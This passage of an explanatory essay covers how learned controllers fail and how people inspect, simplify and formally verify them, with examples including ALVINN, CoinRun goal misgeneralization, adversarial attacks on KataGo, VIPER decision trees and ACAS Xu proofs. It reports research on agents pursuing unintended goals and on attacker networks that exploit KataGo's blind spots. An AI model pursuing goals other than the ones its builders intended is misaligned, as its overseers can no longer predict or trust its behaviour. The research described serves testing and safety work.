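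Other researchers look for warning signs of failure while the robot works. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on 500 runs to search for features that accompany success or failure, and *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) has a similar aim. Such methods need examples of failure to learn from, so they suit faults already seen in tests better than new ones.

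Activation copying could be more useful for diagnosing failures, such as when a robot puts a bowl in the wrong cupboard and the log doesn't show which part of the model caused the error. Engineers could rerun the episode in simulation, replacing the vision-language activations with those from a successful run of the same task. If the robot then finds the right cupboard, the movement part probably works. They would have to repeat this check for each new version of the model, since Häon and colleagues found that the meaning of a unit can change between models and tasks.

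## Did the builders foresee how their controllers fail?

In the four cases below, a near-accident on the road, a rearranged game and two automated searches for weaknesses revealed the faults. Researchers also looked inside some of these networks, but mostly after they knew what was wrong.

### ALVINN and the bridge

ALVINN was a road-following network that Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University around 1990. It took images from a camera and a laser range finder and output a steering direction. In an early paper, *ALVINN*, Pomerleau trained it on simulated pictures of roads and reported that it could follow real roads "under certain field conditions".

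By 1991 Pomerleau was training the network on the road. Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, a reprint of a 2016 feature from *Nature*, describes how he drove a Humvee for a few minutes while the network learned to copy his steering, and then let the network drive. This seemed to work well until the Humvee came to a bridge and suddenly swerved to one side. He grabbed the wheel just in time to avoid a crash.

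Back in the lab, he tested the network's responses to many images and found that it had been using roadside grass to judge where the road went. The bridge had no grass. On a road with grass on both sides, steering by the grass and steering by the road produce the same commands, so a few minutes of imitation did not train the network to use the road instead of the grass.

The network was small. A version from about that time had 960 inputs, 5 hidden units and 30 outputs, for a total of 4,950 weights, about as many as one of the Supreme Commander 2 networks. Pomerleau wanted to understand how the network worked as part of his thesis, and he had access to every weight. According to Scientific American, he discovered the problem only after extensive testing with images. He may have recorded the activity of the hidden units as well as the steering during those tests, but he still needed the right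 images to expose the problem.

### The coin and the cheese

In the next case, researchers suspected the fault before they trained the network. In 2019, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed that an agent might learn to go to a place instead of to the thing it always found there, according to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). Langosco, Koch and colleagues tested this idea in several games in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

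One of them was CoinRun, a game that Hilton and colleagues had also used. The agent's only reward was 10 points for the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skill in a new situation but behaves as if it had a different goal from the one its builders rewarded. By changing the reward, Sony stopped Gran Turismo Sophy from crashing on purpose, but that would not help in CoinRun, where the reward was already correct.

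| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Usually ran past it to the end |
| Maze | Cheese in the top-right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top-right corner |
| Maze with a line | Yellow line as the goal | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem 89% of the time (102 trials) |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

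The success rate in CoinRun overstates how well an agent has learned to go for the coin. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the usual way got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent, used to show how often an agent gets the coin just by passing through, got it in 55.50%. The difference could easily be because the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent went past the coin and then jumped up and down forever.

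In the yellow gem example, a builder could have foreseen that the goal was ambiguous, because exactly the same training could have been used to teach the agent to find lines or to find yellow things. But the builder could not have worked out from the training alone that the agent would usually go by colour.

Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's "critic", the part that estimates future reward during training. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was there, and a saliency map marked the end wall at least as strongly as the coin. When the researchers made the wall passable, though, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The part that chose the actions kept moving the agent right, even though the critic's estimates were highest near the wall. Inspecting one part of the trained system had wrongly suggested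 that the agent was heading for the wall, and the researchers discovered the error by changing the game.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper, reports that agents trained with coins throughout the last 20% of the level could find coins anywhere. The problem in the maze was harder to fix. The mouse still relied on location when the cheese varied within a small region of the corner, and the researchers had to make the region quite large to stop this.

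Other researchers later looked inside the maze networks. TurnTrout (2023) notes in *Interpreting a Maze-Solving Network* that the work that found the 11 cheese channels began with a network from this study. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) used saliency and feature maps to show a maze network's preference for the top-right corner. Moving the cheese had already revealed that preference.

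### KataGo and the ring of stones

KataGo plays the board game Go far better than any human. Players of Go take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. These points are called the group's liberties. KataGo's neural network learned by playing against itself. It suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search program uses the network to look ahead. The amount of search is measured in "visits" per move.

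Go players had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) knew of nobody who had exploited the weaknesses they reported in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to beat. Its developer, David Wu, had some warning. A couple of years earlier, he had tested other Go networks and found that they struggled with a rare kind of position, in which a group of stones forms a ring, but his tests didn't show that an opponent could bring that position about in nearly every game.

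Wang and colleagues trained a second network purely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. Their first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo used no search. They then added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

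They trained another attacker against this version, and it found a different weakness. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. This worked against KataGo without the passing rule as well:

| KataGo's search per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
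| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, a single move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer. The attacker plays so badly that amateurs beat it. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

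A Go expert on the team learned the trick by studying the attacker's games. Without computer help, he beat a top-ranked KataGo bot online in more than 90% of games. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) set out to test Wu's explanation. KataGo's network is convolutional, so its ordinary layers pass information only between nearby points. Wu thinks it learned to judge a group by adding up liberties from stone to stone. This works for a line of stones but can go wrong for a ring.

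Suppose a group has twelve stones with one liberty each. In every layer, each stone adds its own liberty to the number it received from the stone before and passes the total to the next. In a line, the last stone eventually counts 12, and more layers don't change this because the first stone has nothing before it. In a ring, every stone has one before it, so the count keeps growing. It is 12 after twelve layers and 24 after twenty-four, which is twice the real number of liberties. A program that counted this way would not try to save the ring.

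Wu also estimated that large rings of this kind occur in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games, so a network could use the faulty method and lose very little in training. When he edited positions to break the ring but kept their other important features, the network stopped misjudging them. This is good evidence that the ring matters, but it doesn't show that the network counts liberties in this way.

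Wang and colleagues looked for the fault in KataGo by comparing its activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one without. The activations were similar in layer 25, but a few channels in layer 26 differed sharply. The same channels changed when Wu trained KataGo on ring positions. This narrows the search for the mechanism, but the researchers could make the comparison only because they already knew that rings were the problem.

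Tseng and colleagues tested Wu's explanation by training a Go program with a transformer, a kind of network in which distant parts of the board can exchange information in a single layer. At 65,536 visits per move, the program lost 78% of its games to a ring attack, so the weakness doesn't require a convolutional network. Wu could still be right about what happens inside KataGo, because a different network might produce the same misjudgement in another way. The shortage of rings in training could affect both networks. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it.

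### Repairing KataGo

Wu began repairing KataGo in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original attacker soon stopped winning. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the repaired program, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, again by capturing a ring.

Tseng and colleagues then tested later versions of this repair and two repairs of their own. One was the transformer, and the other was nine rounds of training KataGo to beat the latest attacker and then training an attacker to beat the new KataGo. All three results below are for 65,536 visits per move.

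| Repair | Win rate of the new attack |
|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (KataGo network from May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Transformer instead of a convolutional network | 78% |

The repaired programs usually beat the attacks they had trained against but lost to new variations. Human players find the differences between these attacks subtle and can defend against one about as easily as another. The search also found a separate fault, the "gift" attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and a rule against repeating a position then stops it from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games against a December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 visits.

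The repairs did make KataGo harder to beat. After the nine rounds, a freshly trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Much more training of this kind might work. KataGo has changed since these tests and now supports transformers, so the figures may not describe its current version.

### Small pushes in the right order

Training or searching for an opponent also works against robots, where the opponent is a series of disturbances. Learned walking controllers had coped well with pushes and noisy sensors in ordinary tests. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) searched automatically for sequences of disturbances that would make four-legged robots fail. They found that well-chosen sequences of small disturbances could make even state-of-the-art controllers fail badly.

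Ordinary testing can easily miss such a sequence. If a tester can choose one of five small disturbances at each of 20 moments, there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, possible sequences. Simulating a million of them at random would cover about one in 95 million. A search program can do better by keeping the sequences that bring the robot closest to falling and varying those.

A sequence like this shows that a controller can fail, but not how often it will. A Go opponent can choose every move to exploit a weakness, but ordinary hazards like wet stairs aren't arranged to make a robot fall. So the fleet tests that Boston Dynamics runs on Spot give a better estimate of how often a robot will fall in normal use. The search is more useful for finding falls that the fleet might not encounter for years, or that someone might cause deliberately.

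The sequence doesn't show why the robot fell, either. An engineer can replay it and add it to the robot's training, but the experience with KataGo suggests running the search again afterwards, because a slightly different sequence may make the retrained robot fall.

### Testing and inspection compared

Nobody found any of these faults by examining a network's weights or activations. One reason is that inspection works best when a researcher knows what to compare. An automated attack doesn't require a theory about the fault, so it could find both the ring and the gift without anyone suggesting either. But it takes a lot of computing. Training the ring attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

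The work on brick colours in Breakout comes closest to an exception, because saliency totals suggested a weakness that a test then confirmed. This method is useful for choosing tests, but the saliency maps of Pong networks did not reveal a weakness in those networks.

Inspection can also make a repair look more complete than it is. In KataGo, training on ring positions changed the layer 26 channels in much the same way as breaking the ring did. New ring attacks still beat later versions that had the same kind of training, so a builder who saw only the channel changes might have wrongly concluded that the network now understood rings.

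Four cases are too few to show how useful inspection will be. Pomerleau had few of the tools that researchers use now, and people have put far more work into attacking KataGo than into explaining it. If researchers could show how KataGo evaluates whether a group is safe, they might be able to predict which shapes it will get wrong and check a repair without training a new attacker each time. So far, they have found only some of the channels involved.

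### Hand-written controllers fail too

A defender of learned controllers can reply that programmers don't foresee every failure of their own code either. Spot's old controller and the hand-written AI in Supreme Commander 2 both needed repairs for unforeseen failures. Programmers can read a program without having thought of every situation in which it will run.

The difference is clearer in repairs. A programmer could easily write the faulty liberty counter described above and not notice the problem until someone built a ring. But she could then follow the count around the ring, see that it includes the same liberties twice, and change the program to mark each liberty it has counted. That would fix the count for rings of every size and shape. KataGo's developer instead had to supply examples of rings, and the network learned to handle some better than others.

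This advantage has limits, because a readable rule can still be hard to change safely, as Spot's engineers found. Retraining can also fix a problem broadly, as it did in CoinRun, where the agent learned to look for the coin after training with a few randomly placed coins. And although a programmer can write a perfect liberty counter, nobody has written a Go program entirely by hand that plays anywhere near as well as KataGo.

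## Can a controller that people can read do the same job?

A computer can produce a readable controller by copying a trained network into a set of yes-or-no questions, searching for a short program that scores well, or training a small network whose structure people have designed. On simple tasks, the result often performs as well as an ordinary network. On harder tasks, it tends to score lower or grow too large to read, and nearly every method has trouble with camera images.

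### A tree for the balancing robot

A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no questions in which each answer leads to another question or to an action. Here is a made-up tree for the two-wheeled balancing robot, simplified so that the robot chooses only a direction:

- Is the robot leaning forward?
  - Yes. Is it swinging back faster than 0.2?
    - Yes: drive backward.
    - No: drive forward.
  - No. Is it swinging forward faster than 0.2?
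    - Yes: drive forward.
    - No: drive backward.

The robot drives in the direction it is leaning unless it is already swinging back upright quickly, in which case it drives the other way. The tree's seven nodes are three questions and four actions, which researchers call leaves.

This tree is easy to remember, but it only approximates the original formula, u = 2x1 + x2. With a lean of 0.05 and a rate of −0.15, the formula gives −0.05, which means backward, while the tree gives forward. They can disagree because each question in the tree compares only one reading with a fixed threshold, while the formula combines both readings.

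Matching the strength of the command takes far more questions. Suppose both readings range from −0.5 to 0.5, each leaf holds one fixed command, and every command must be within 0.05 of the formula. The formula's value can then vary by at most 0.1 within a leaf, so the largest area a leaf can cover is 0.025 by 0.05. The full range of readings has an area of 1, so the tree needs at least 800 leaves to replace a formula with two numbers.

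### How VIPER copies a network

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a method for copying a trained network into a decision tree. VIPER needs the network's actions and its estimates of how much reward will follow each possible action.

1. Run the network and record each situation together with the action it takes.
2. Give each situation a weight, which is the estimated value of following the network minus the estimated value of the worst action.
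3. Draw a sample of the recorded situations in proportion to their weights, and fit a tree to it.
4. Run the tree. Record the situations it gets into, together with the action the network would have taken in each, and add them to the collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the best tree.

Step 4 shows the tree how to recover from its own mistakes, including ones the network may never make. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) produced about 40,000 copies of networks and found that copying worked less well without this step on classic control tasks and simulated robots (*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*).

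The weights focus the tree's training on situations where a mistake does the most harm. Suppose that in Pong, while the ball is far away, the network estimates a value of 0.90 for its chosen action and 0.88 for the worst one, which gives a weight of 0.02. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, the values might be 0.90 and −0.60, for a weight of 1.5. VIPER would sample the second situation 75 times as often as the first.

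Bastani and colleagues use a small example to show why counting matching actions isn't enough to judge a copy of a network. In a corridor, the network walks left and turns off just before the end to collect a prize. A copy that always walks left matches the network everywhere except at the turn, but gets no prize. A copy that always walks right acts differently from the network almost everywhere, but reaches a prize at the other end that is nearly as large.

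| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (balance a pole on a moving cart) | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Toy Pong (one paddle and a wall) | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three scores are the maximum possible. In Atari Pong, a similar method without the weights needed 7,967 nodes for a perfect score, about ten times as many as VIPER. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not perform as well as trees of their size can.

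The half-cheetah tree lost only 4% of the score, but it contains 4,878 questions. Reading them once at ten seconds each would take over 13 hours. A comparison with the balancing robot suggests that the tree is large partly because the half-cheetah's controller has to set six continuous torques from 17 inputs.

### How much performance the trees lose

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, copied networks into trees with no more than 1,024 leaves. These are some of their average scores before pruning:

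| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 488 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| Lunar Lander (land a spacecraft gently) | 149 | 233 |
| Half-cheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The 2026 half-cheetah tree scored 44% lower than its network, and the walker tree scored 54% lower. VIPER's 2018 half-cheetah tree scored only 4% lower than its network, but that network scored less than half as much as the 2026 one. If the two versions of the task are comparable, the 2026 tree outscored both VIPER's tree and the network it copied. The share of the score that a tree keeps therefore depends partly on how good the network was.

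Ringer and Tokic then removed branches and tested each smaller tree by running it. They cut a cart-pole tree from eight leaves to six without losing performance. For a version of Lunar Lander with continuous commands, a tree with 1,024 leaves kept 90% of the network's score, one with 126 kept 62%, and one with 32 kept 78%. The scores varied widely between runs, so the 32-leaf tree may not be better than the 126-leaf one, but it is easier to read.

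Kohler and colleagues compared trees, linear formulas and very small networks, and found that no one form gave the best balance between score and simplicity on every task. A tree was best in Pong, and a small network was best in Lunar Lander. In Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 inputs in their version, none of the copies reached the score the researchers counted as solving the game. This included the small networks, so the tree structure alone does not explain the failure.

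A tree trained directly can also perform worse once it is made readable. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trained trees whose questions had gradual answers between yes and no, because training can adjust those a little at a time. The researchers then converted them to ordinary yes-or-no questions. On cart-pole, the score barely changed, from 500 to 499.5. On Lunar Lander, it fell from 97.9 to −88, while an ordinary network scored 87.7. In a simulated wildfire-tracking task, the readable tree scored −36.4, better than the network's −86.7.

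### Programs and formulas

A program can use a calculation where a decision tree needs many separate thresholds. In *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search*, Gumin, Liu and colleagues (2026) searched for short programs to control characters in 14 games, including lawn mowing, hiding and football. As in reinforcement learning, the designer supplies the game and a reward. The programming language includes functions that measure the distance to objects in a given direction or find the direction in which some quantity is largest.

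The search tries the shortest programs first and skips redundant ones. For example, "if not b, do A, otherwise do B" is equivalent to "if b, do B, otherwise do A", so it tests only one of them. In many cases, this exhaustive search, running on one laptop, found programs more efficiently than a language model that wrote complete programs. The best results came from having the language model write an outline with gaps and using the search to fill them.

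In one game, a mouse collects cheese and can press a button to make more. The search found a program that has the mouse press the button until the map is full of cheese, and only then collect it. Gumin and colleagues call this surprising. A designer who dislikes it can find the line responsible and change it, which Robbins could not do with the networks in Supreme Commander 2. The comparison was between ways of finding programs, so it doesn't measure what a designer gives up by not using a network.

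*Code Evolution for Control* (2026) reports that programs written by a language model and improved by repeated selection perform competitively with learned networks. One weakness of such methods is that the language model has to guess the constants in the program. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) therefore adds a numerical search to tune them.

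Formulas are the least common form of readable controller in the 88 works counted by *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, and trees are the most common. Kohler and colleagues print one set of formulas for MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley to get up the hill on the right. With p for position and v for velocity, the controller calculates three scores and takes the action with the highest:

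push left = 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575

coast = −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.63

push right = −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

| Position | Velocity | Push left | Coast | Push right | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (near the bottom) | −0.02 | 0.71 | −0.98 | 0.27 | Push left |
| −0.5 | 0.02 | −0.53 | −0.08 | 0.60 | Push right |
| 0.2 (on the right slope) | 0.05 | −0.77 | 0.46 | 0.31 | Coast |

Near the bottom and at these speeds, the controller pushes the car in the direction it is already moving, which makes it swing higher. On the right-hand slope, it lets the car coast if the car is moving fast enough. The controller consists of nine numbers, but few people would see the rocking strategy in them without trying some readings as inputs.

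### Small networks with a designed structure

Builders can also decide what the parts of a network are for before training it. In *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion*, Bhattasali, Cui and colleagues (2026) did this for an improved version of the simulated rat body that Merel's team had used. They based the controller on circuits biologists have found in mammals' spinal cords.

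One part of the controller produces a rhythm for each leg and coordinates the legs, and another converts the target speed into a signal that changes the rhythm. A third part processes sensory signals from the body, and a fourth turns the rhythm into commands to the joints. The researchers fixed the connections in the rhythm part and trained only the sensory and command parts. The controller earned about as much reward as ordinary networks, or more, and moved more like a rat. It could stand, walk, trot and bound without copying recordings of real rats.

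The rhythm part is easier to interpret than most of a trained network because its units stand for known types of neuron. When biologists removed two types in mice, V0v and V0d, bounding was the only coordinated gait left. Bhattasali and colleagues switched off the same types in their simulation, and the simulated rat switched from trotting to bounding. When they reduced these neurons' activity gradually, the rat kept trotting until about 35% of the activity was left, and by about 10% it was bounding.

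How the trained parts work is less certain. Bhattasali and colleagues describe the solutions that training found for them as plausible but not unique. A builder knows what each part has to do, but would still have to study the weights to learn how it does it.

Lechner, Hasani and colleagues used a design inspired by small animals' nervous systems to keep a car in its lane (*Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, 2020). The part that steers has 19 neurons and 253 connections, and takes 32 features as inputs (Grosu, *Neural circuit policies*). The complete system is larger, but Yuan (2020) reports that it is still 63 times smaller than a leading image-processing network for the task.

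In AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020), Hasani claims that "the role of every single cell at any driving decision can be identified". This is believable for 19 neurons because a person can study them one at a time, though they are harder to analyse than the three to five neurons in Beer's walking circuits. But the 32 features these neurons combine come from a separate network that processes the camera picture. Someone who knew exactly how the neurons combined the features would still have to find out what on the road produced them.

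Hasani also says that the network focuses on the curbside and the horizon, and calls this "highly desirable". That focus may be desirable, but ALVINN also used the side of the road to steer, and it failed on a bridge with no grass. A better test of the new network would be to drive it somewhere without a curb.

### Why camera images are difficult

A decision tree needs inputs that mean something on their own, and a single pixel rarely does. In Pong, a tree can usefully test whether the ball is above the paddle. If its inputs were the brightness of each pixel, it would need separate tests for each position of the ball, because the ball covers different pixels as it moves.

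Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, get around this by using a network to compress the picture. It turns four Atari frames, or 28,224 numbers, into 16 features, and the tree uses only those. In Ms. Pac-Man, the trees scored almost exactly as well as two of the networks they copied. (A third network only ever took one action, so copying it proved nothing.)

One of those trees chooses action 7 after checking that feature 13 (6.81) is above 0.81, then that feature 7 (0) is below 1.97, and then that feature 11 (11.71) is below 20.08. These steps are easy to follow, but nobody could tell from them whether Ms. Pac-Man is chasing a pellet or fleeing a ghost. Qian and colleagues leave the task of giving the features a meaning to future work.

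They also tried Lunar Lander, where the inputs are quantities such as speed and angle, so people can understand the trees' questions without further work. The trees scored between 46% and 82% as much as the networks they copied. The tree that scored 46% as much agreed with its network in 78% of situations. A different kind of copy agreed in only 73% but scored almost twice as much as the network, so the problem in the corridor example does occur in practice.

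Bastani's and Kohler's teams gave their Atari controllers lists of positions and speeds instead of pictures. VIPER's Pong tree is given information about the ball and its own paddle but not the opponent's, so its builders know it can't play by watching the opponent, as some Pong networks do. But another program has to find the ball in the picture, and if that program is a network, people still can't read part of the controller.

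Recognising objects from images is less of a problem for many game characters than for robots, because a game can give a controller positions and speeds directly. A household robot has to recognise a cup from its camera images before it can use a readable rule about cups.

### Can people predict what a readable controller will do?

Only a few of these projects tested readability on people. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, 15 people received a cart-pole decision tree, a list of rules and a neural network with simplified weights, and worked out what each would do in five situations. They were faster with the tree and the list than with the network, and rated them easier to use. When shown the unsimplified network, they consistently said they would have given up if they had been asked to use it.

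In a larger study, *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), 231 people predicted an agent's actions. Overall, they predicted more accurately with a tree than with a written description, but people with little computing experience did better with one version of the written description than with the tree.

Qian and colleagues asked 50 people to work out which action a Ms. Pac-Man tree would choose. This tests whether people can follow the tree's rules. It doesn't test whether they can predict the next move by watching the game, because the screen doesn't show the value of feature 13. Neither this study nor the one with 15 people varied the size of the tree, so they don't show how large a tree can be before people can no longer use it.

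Researchers often estimate how readable a controller is without testing it on people. Ringer and Tokic count a tree's leaves, and say that user studies are still needed. Kohler and colleagues measure how long a computer takes to choose an action and how much space the controller's code takes up. Trees are simpler than networks by the first measure, because choosing an action requires following only one path through the tree. By the second measure, a small network can be simpler than a tree.

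Bastani and colleagues limited their Pong trees to a depth of 16, so a person who has the inputs can predict any single action by answering at most 16 questions. To understand the whole strategy, though, the person would have to make sense of all 384 questions in the tree.

People who can read every rule in a small tree may still need an automated check to learn what those rules will do over many steps of play. Bastani and colleagues' toy Pong tree had only 31 nodes and a perfect score in tests, but an automated check found a starting position from which it could lose. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The original network did not fail from that position, so the copying may have introduced the fault.

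The tree's advantage was that the researchers could repair it by hand. They found the situations in which it chose a bad action and added one question at the top that moves the paddle in a safer direction in those cases.

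## What can be guaranteed about a controller nobody can fully explain?

The automated check that found the losing position in the toy Pong tree is an example of formal verification, which means proving that a controller meets a stated condition for every input in a stated range. Computer programs can do this for many neural networks too, even when nobody can explain how the network works. They usually prove a limit on the network's output. Proving what a robot will do is harder, because that also depends on the robot's physics.

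### Proving a limit on the tiny network

Suppose the builder of the two-wheeled balancing robot wants to know how much power the motor might draw. The lean angle x1 and the lean rate x2 each range from −1 to 1. Let z = 2x1 + x2. The network computes h1 = max(0, z) and h2 = max(0, −z), and its estimate of the power is p = h1 + h2.

The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which works out the range of each quantity in turn:

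- z is between −3 and 3.
- h1 and h2 are each between 0 and 3.
- p is between 0 and 6.

This proves that p never exceeds 6. Testing alone could not show this, because there are infinitely many possible readings. But the limit is too loose, because p could reach 6 only if both units were at 3 together, and they are never on at the same time. Interval arithmetic does not account for this because it keeps a separate range for each unit, as if they did not both depend on z.

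The builder can get a tighter limit on p by splitting the problem into two cases. If z is zero or more, h2 is zero and p = z, which is at most 3. If z is negative, h1 is zero and p = −z, which is also at most 3. So p never exceeds 3. It reaches 3 when the lean and the rate are both 1, so no smaller limit is possible.

One split was enough here because h1 is on exactly when h2 is off. In a larger network, each unit might be on or off regardless of the others, so a program may have to check 2ⁿ cases for n units. That is 1,024 cases for 10 units, about a million for 20, and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300.

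Verification programs avoid most of these cases. A narrow range of inputs often determines whether a unit is on. If the builder asks only about leans between 0.5 and 1, for example, z can't be negative, so there is nothing to split. A program can also replace a unit with a straight line that is never below the unit's output. For z between −3 and 3, h1 is at most 0.5z + 1.5 and h2 is at most −0.5z + 1.5. Adding the two lines gives p ≤ 3 without any splitting. In a deep network, the gaps between the lines and the real units add up from layer to layer, so the program splits units when the resulting limit is too loose.

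### Collision warnings for aircraft

The best-known early proofs about a learned controller concern ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its designers had stored the right advice for each situation in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a lot of memory for certified aircraft hardware. As an experiment, engineers trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units and takes five inputs, which are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

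Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote a program to check these networks. Reluplex looks for an input that breaks a stated rule. While it searches, it lets some units temporarily have the wrong output and corrects them one by one. It splits a unit into its on and off cases only after correcting it five times. Often, splitting about 10% of the units settled all the others. The team tested ten rules, including these:

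| Rule | Networks tested | Result | Hours for the cases it settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 |
| In similar situations, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each | Proved for all | 8 and 3.5 |
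| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 |
| If the aircraft are far apart in height, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| If they are far apart in height and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 |

The rule that failed on 35 networks turned out to be too strict. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice, even about a distant aircraft, and the researchers later decided that this was acceptable. Checking the last rule in the table revealed a real fault: for one input, the network's advice differed from the original table. Simulations had already shown the same disagreement, and the plan was to retrain the network.

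A proof is therefore only as useful as the rule someone chose to prove. ACAS Xu is well suited to proofs because its designers had a table of correct answers and could state many rules in one sentence each. Writing down the right torque for Spot's knee on every possible staircase would be much harder.

The time a proof takes also depends on how wide a range of inputs it covers. Katz and colleagues checked at five points whether the advice stayed the same when every input could change by up to a given amount. For one point, the proof took just over four hours with changes of up to 0.1, and six seconds with changes of up to 0.01.

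### The 2026 competition

Verification programs have improved a great deal since then. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 13 programs on 3,618 questions about 553 networks. The ACAS Xu questions are now among the easier ones. Three programs answered all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per question, proving 139 rules and finding counterexamples to 47. Some of these questions had originally taken days or gone unanswered.

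| Questions about | Parameters in each network | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| An image classifier called VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Safety of simulated control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 of 12 |
| Stability of a simulated drone | 275 | 80 of 80 |

The VGG-16 result covers only narrow questions, so it doesn't show that programs can prove any given property of a network that size. Each question was whether small changes to the pixels of one picture could change its label, and in some cases only one pixel was allowed to change. The ACAS Xu rules cover much wider ranges, such as every approach by a distant, slow aircraft. Even for small changes to pictures, programs still can't answer every question. On a set of 60 questions about image classifiers, which the organisers chose to include very hard cases, the best program answered 38.

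The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, uses the two methods applied to the tiny network, replacing units with straight lines and splitting when necessary. It answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main part of the competition.

The verification programs can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a required counterexample. The winner's only mistake was on a set of questions designed to have hard-to-find counterexamples. The runner-up, vibecheck, made no mistakes, although its makers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

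A counterexample can easily be checked by running the network on it, but a claimed proof is harder to check. The organisers accepted a claimed proof unless another program found a counterexample. On 200 questions about one kind of image network, a program called ACT claimed a proof every time, while the next best program claimed 123. ACT may have a better method for these networks, but it also gave wrong answers on other questions, and its full score doesn't confirm the extra 77 proofs. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require every program to write out its proofs so that separate software can check them.

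### Why a limit on the motor doesn't keep a robot upright

The balancing robot's motor command, u = h1 − h2, is always between −3 and 3 for the same range of readings. If someone swapped the signs to make u = h2 − h1, the limits would be the same, but the wheels would drive away from the lean and the robot would fall. To prove that a robot stays up, a builder needs equations for its body as well as its network.

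Here is a made-up set of equations for the balancing robot, with ten steps per second:

new lean = lean + 0.1 × rate

new rate = rate + 0.1 × (lean − u)

The lean appears in the second equation because gravity makes a leaning robot tip faster, while u is the correction from the wheels. Since u = 2 × lean + rate, the second equation becomes:

new rate = 0.9 × rate − 0.1 × lean
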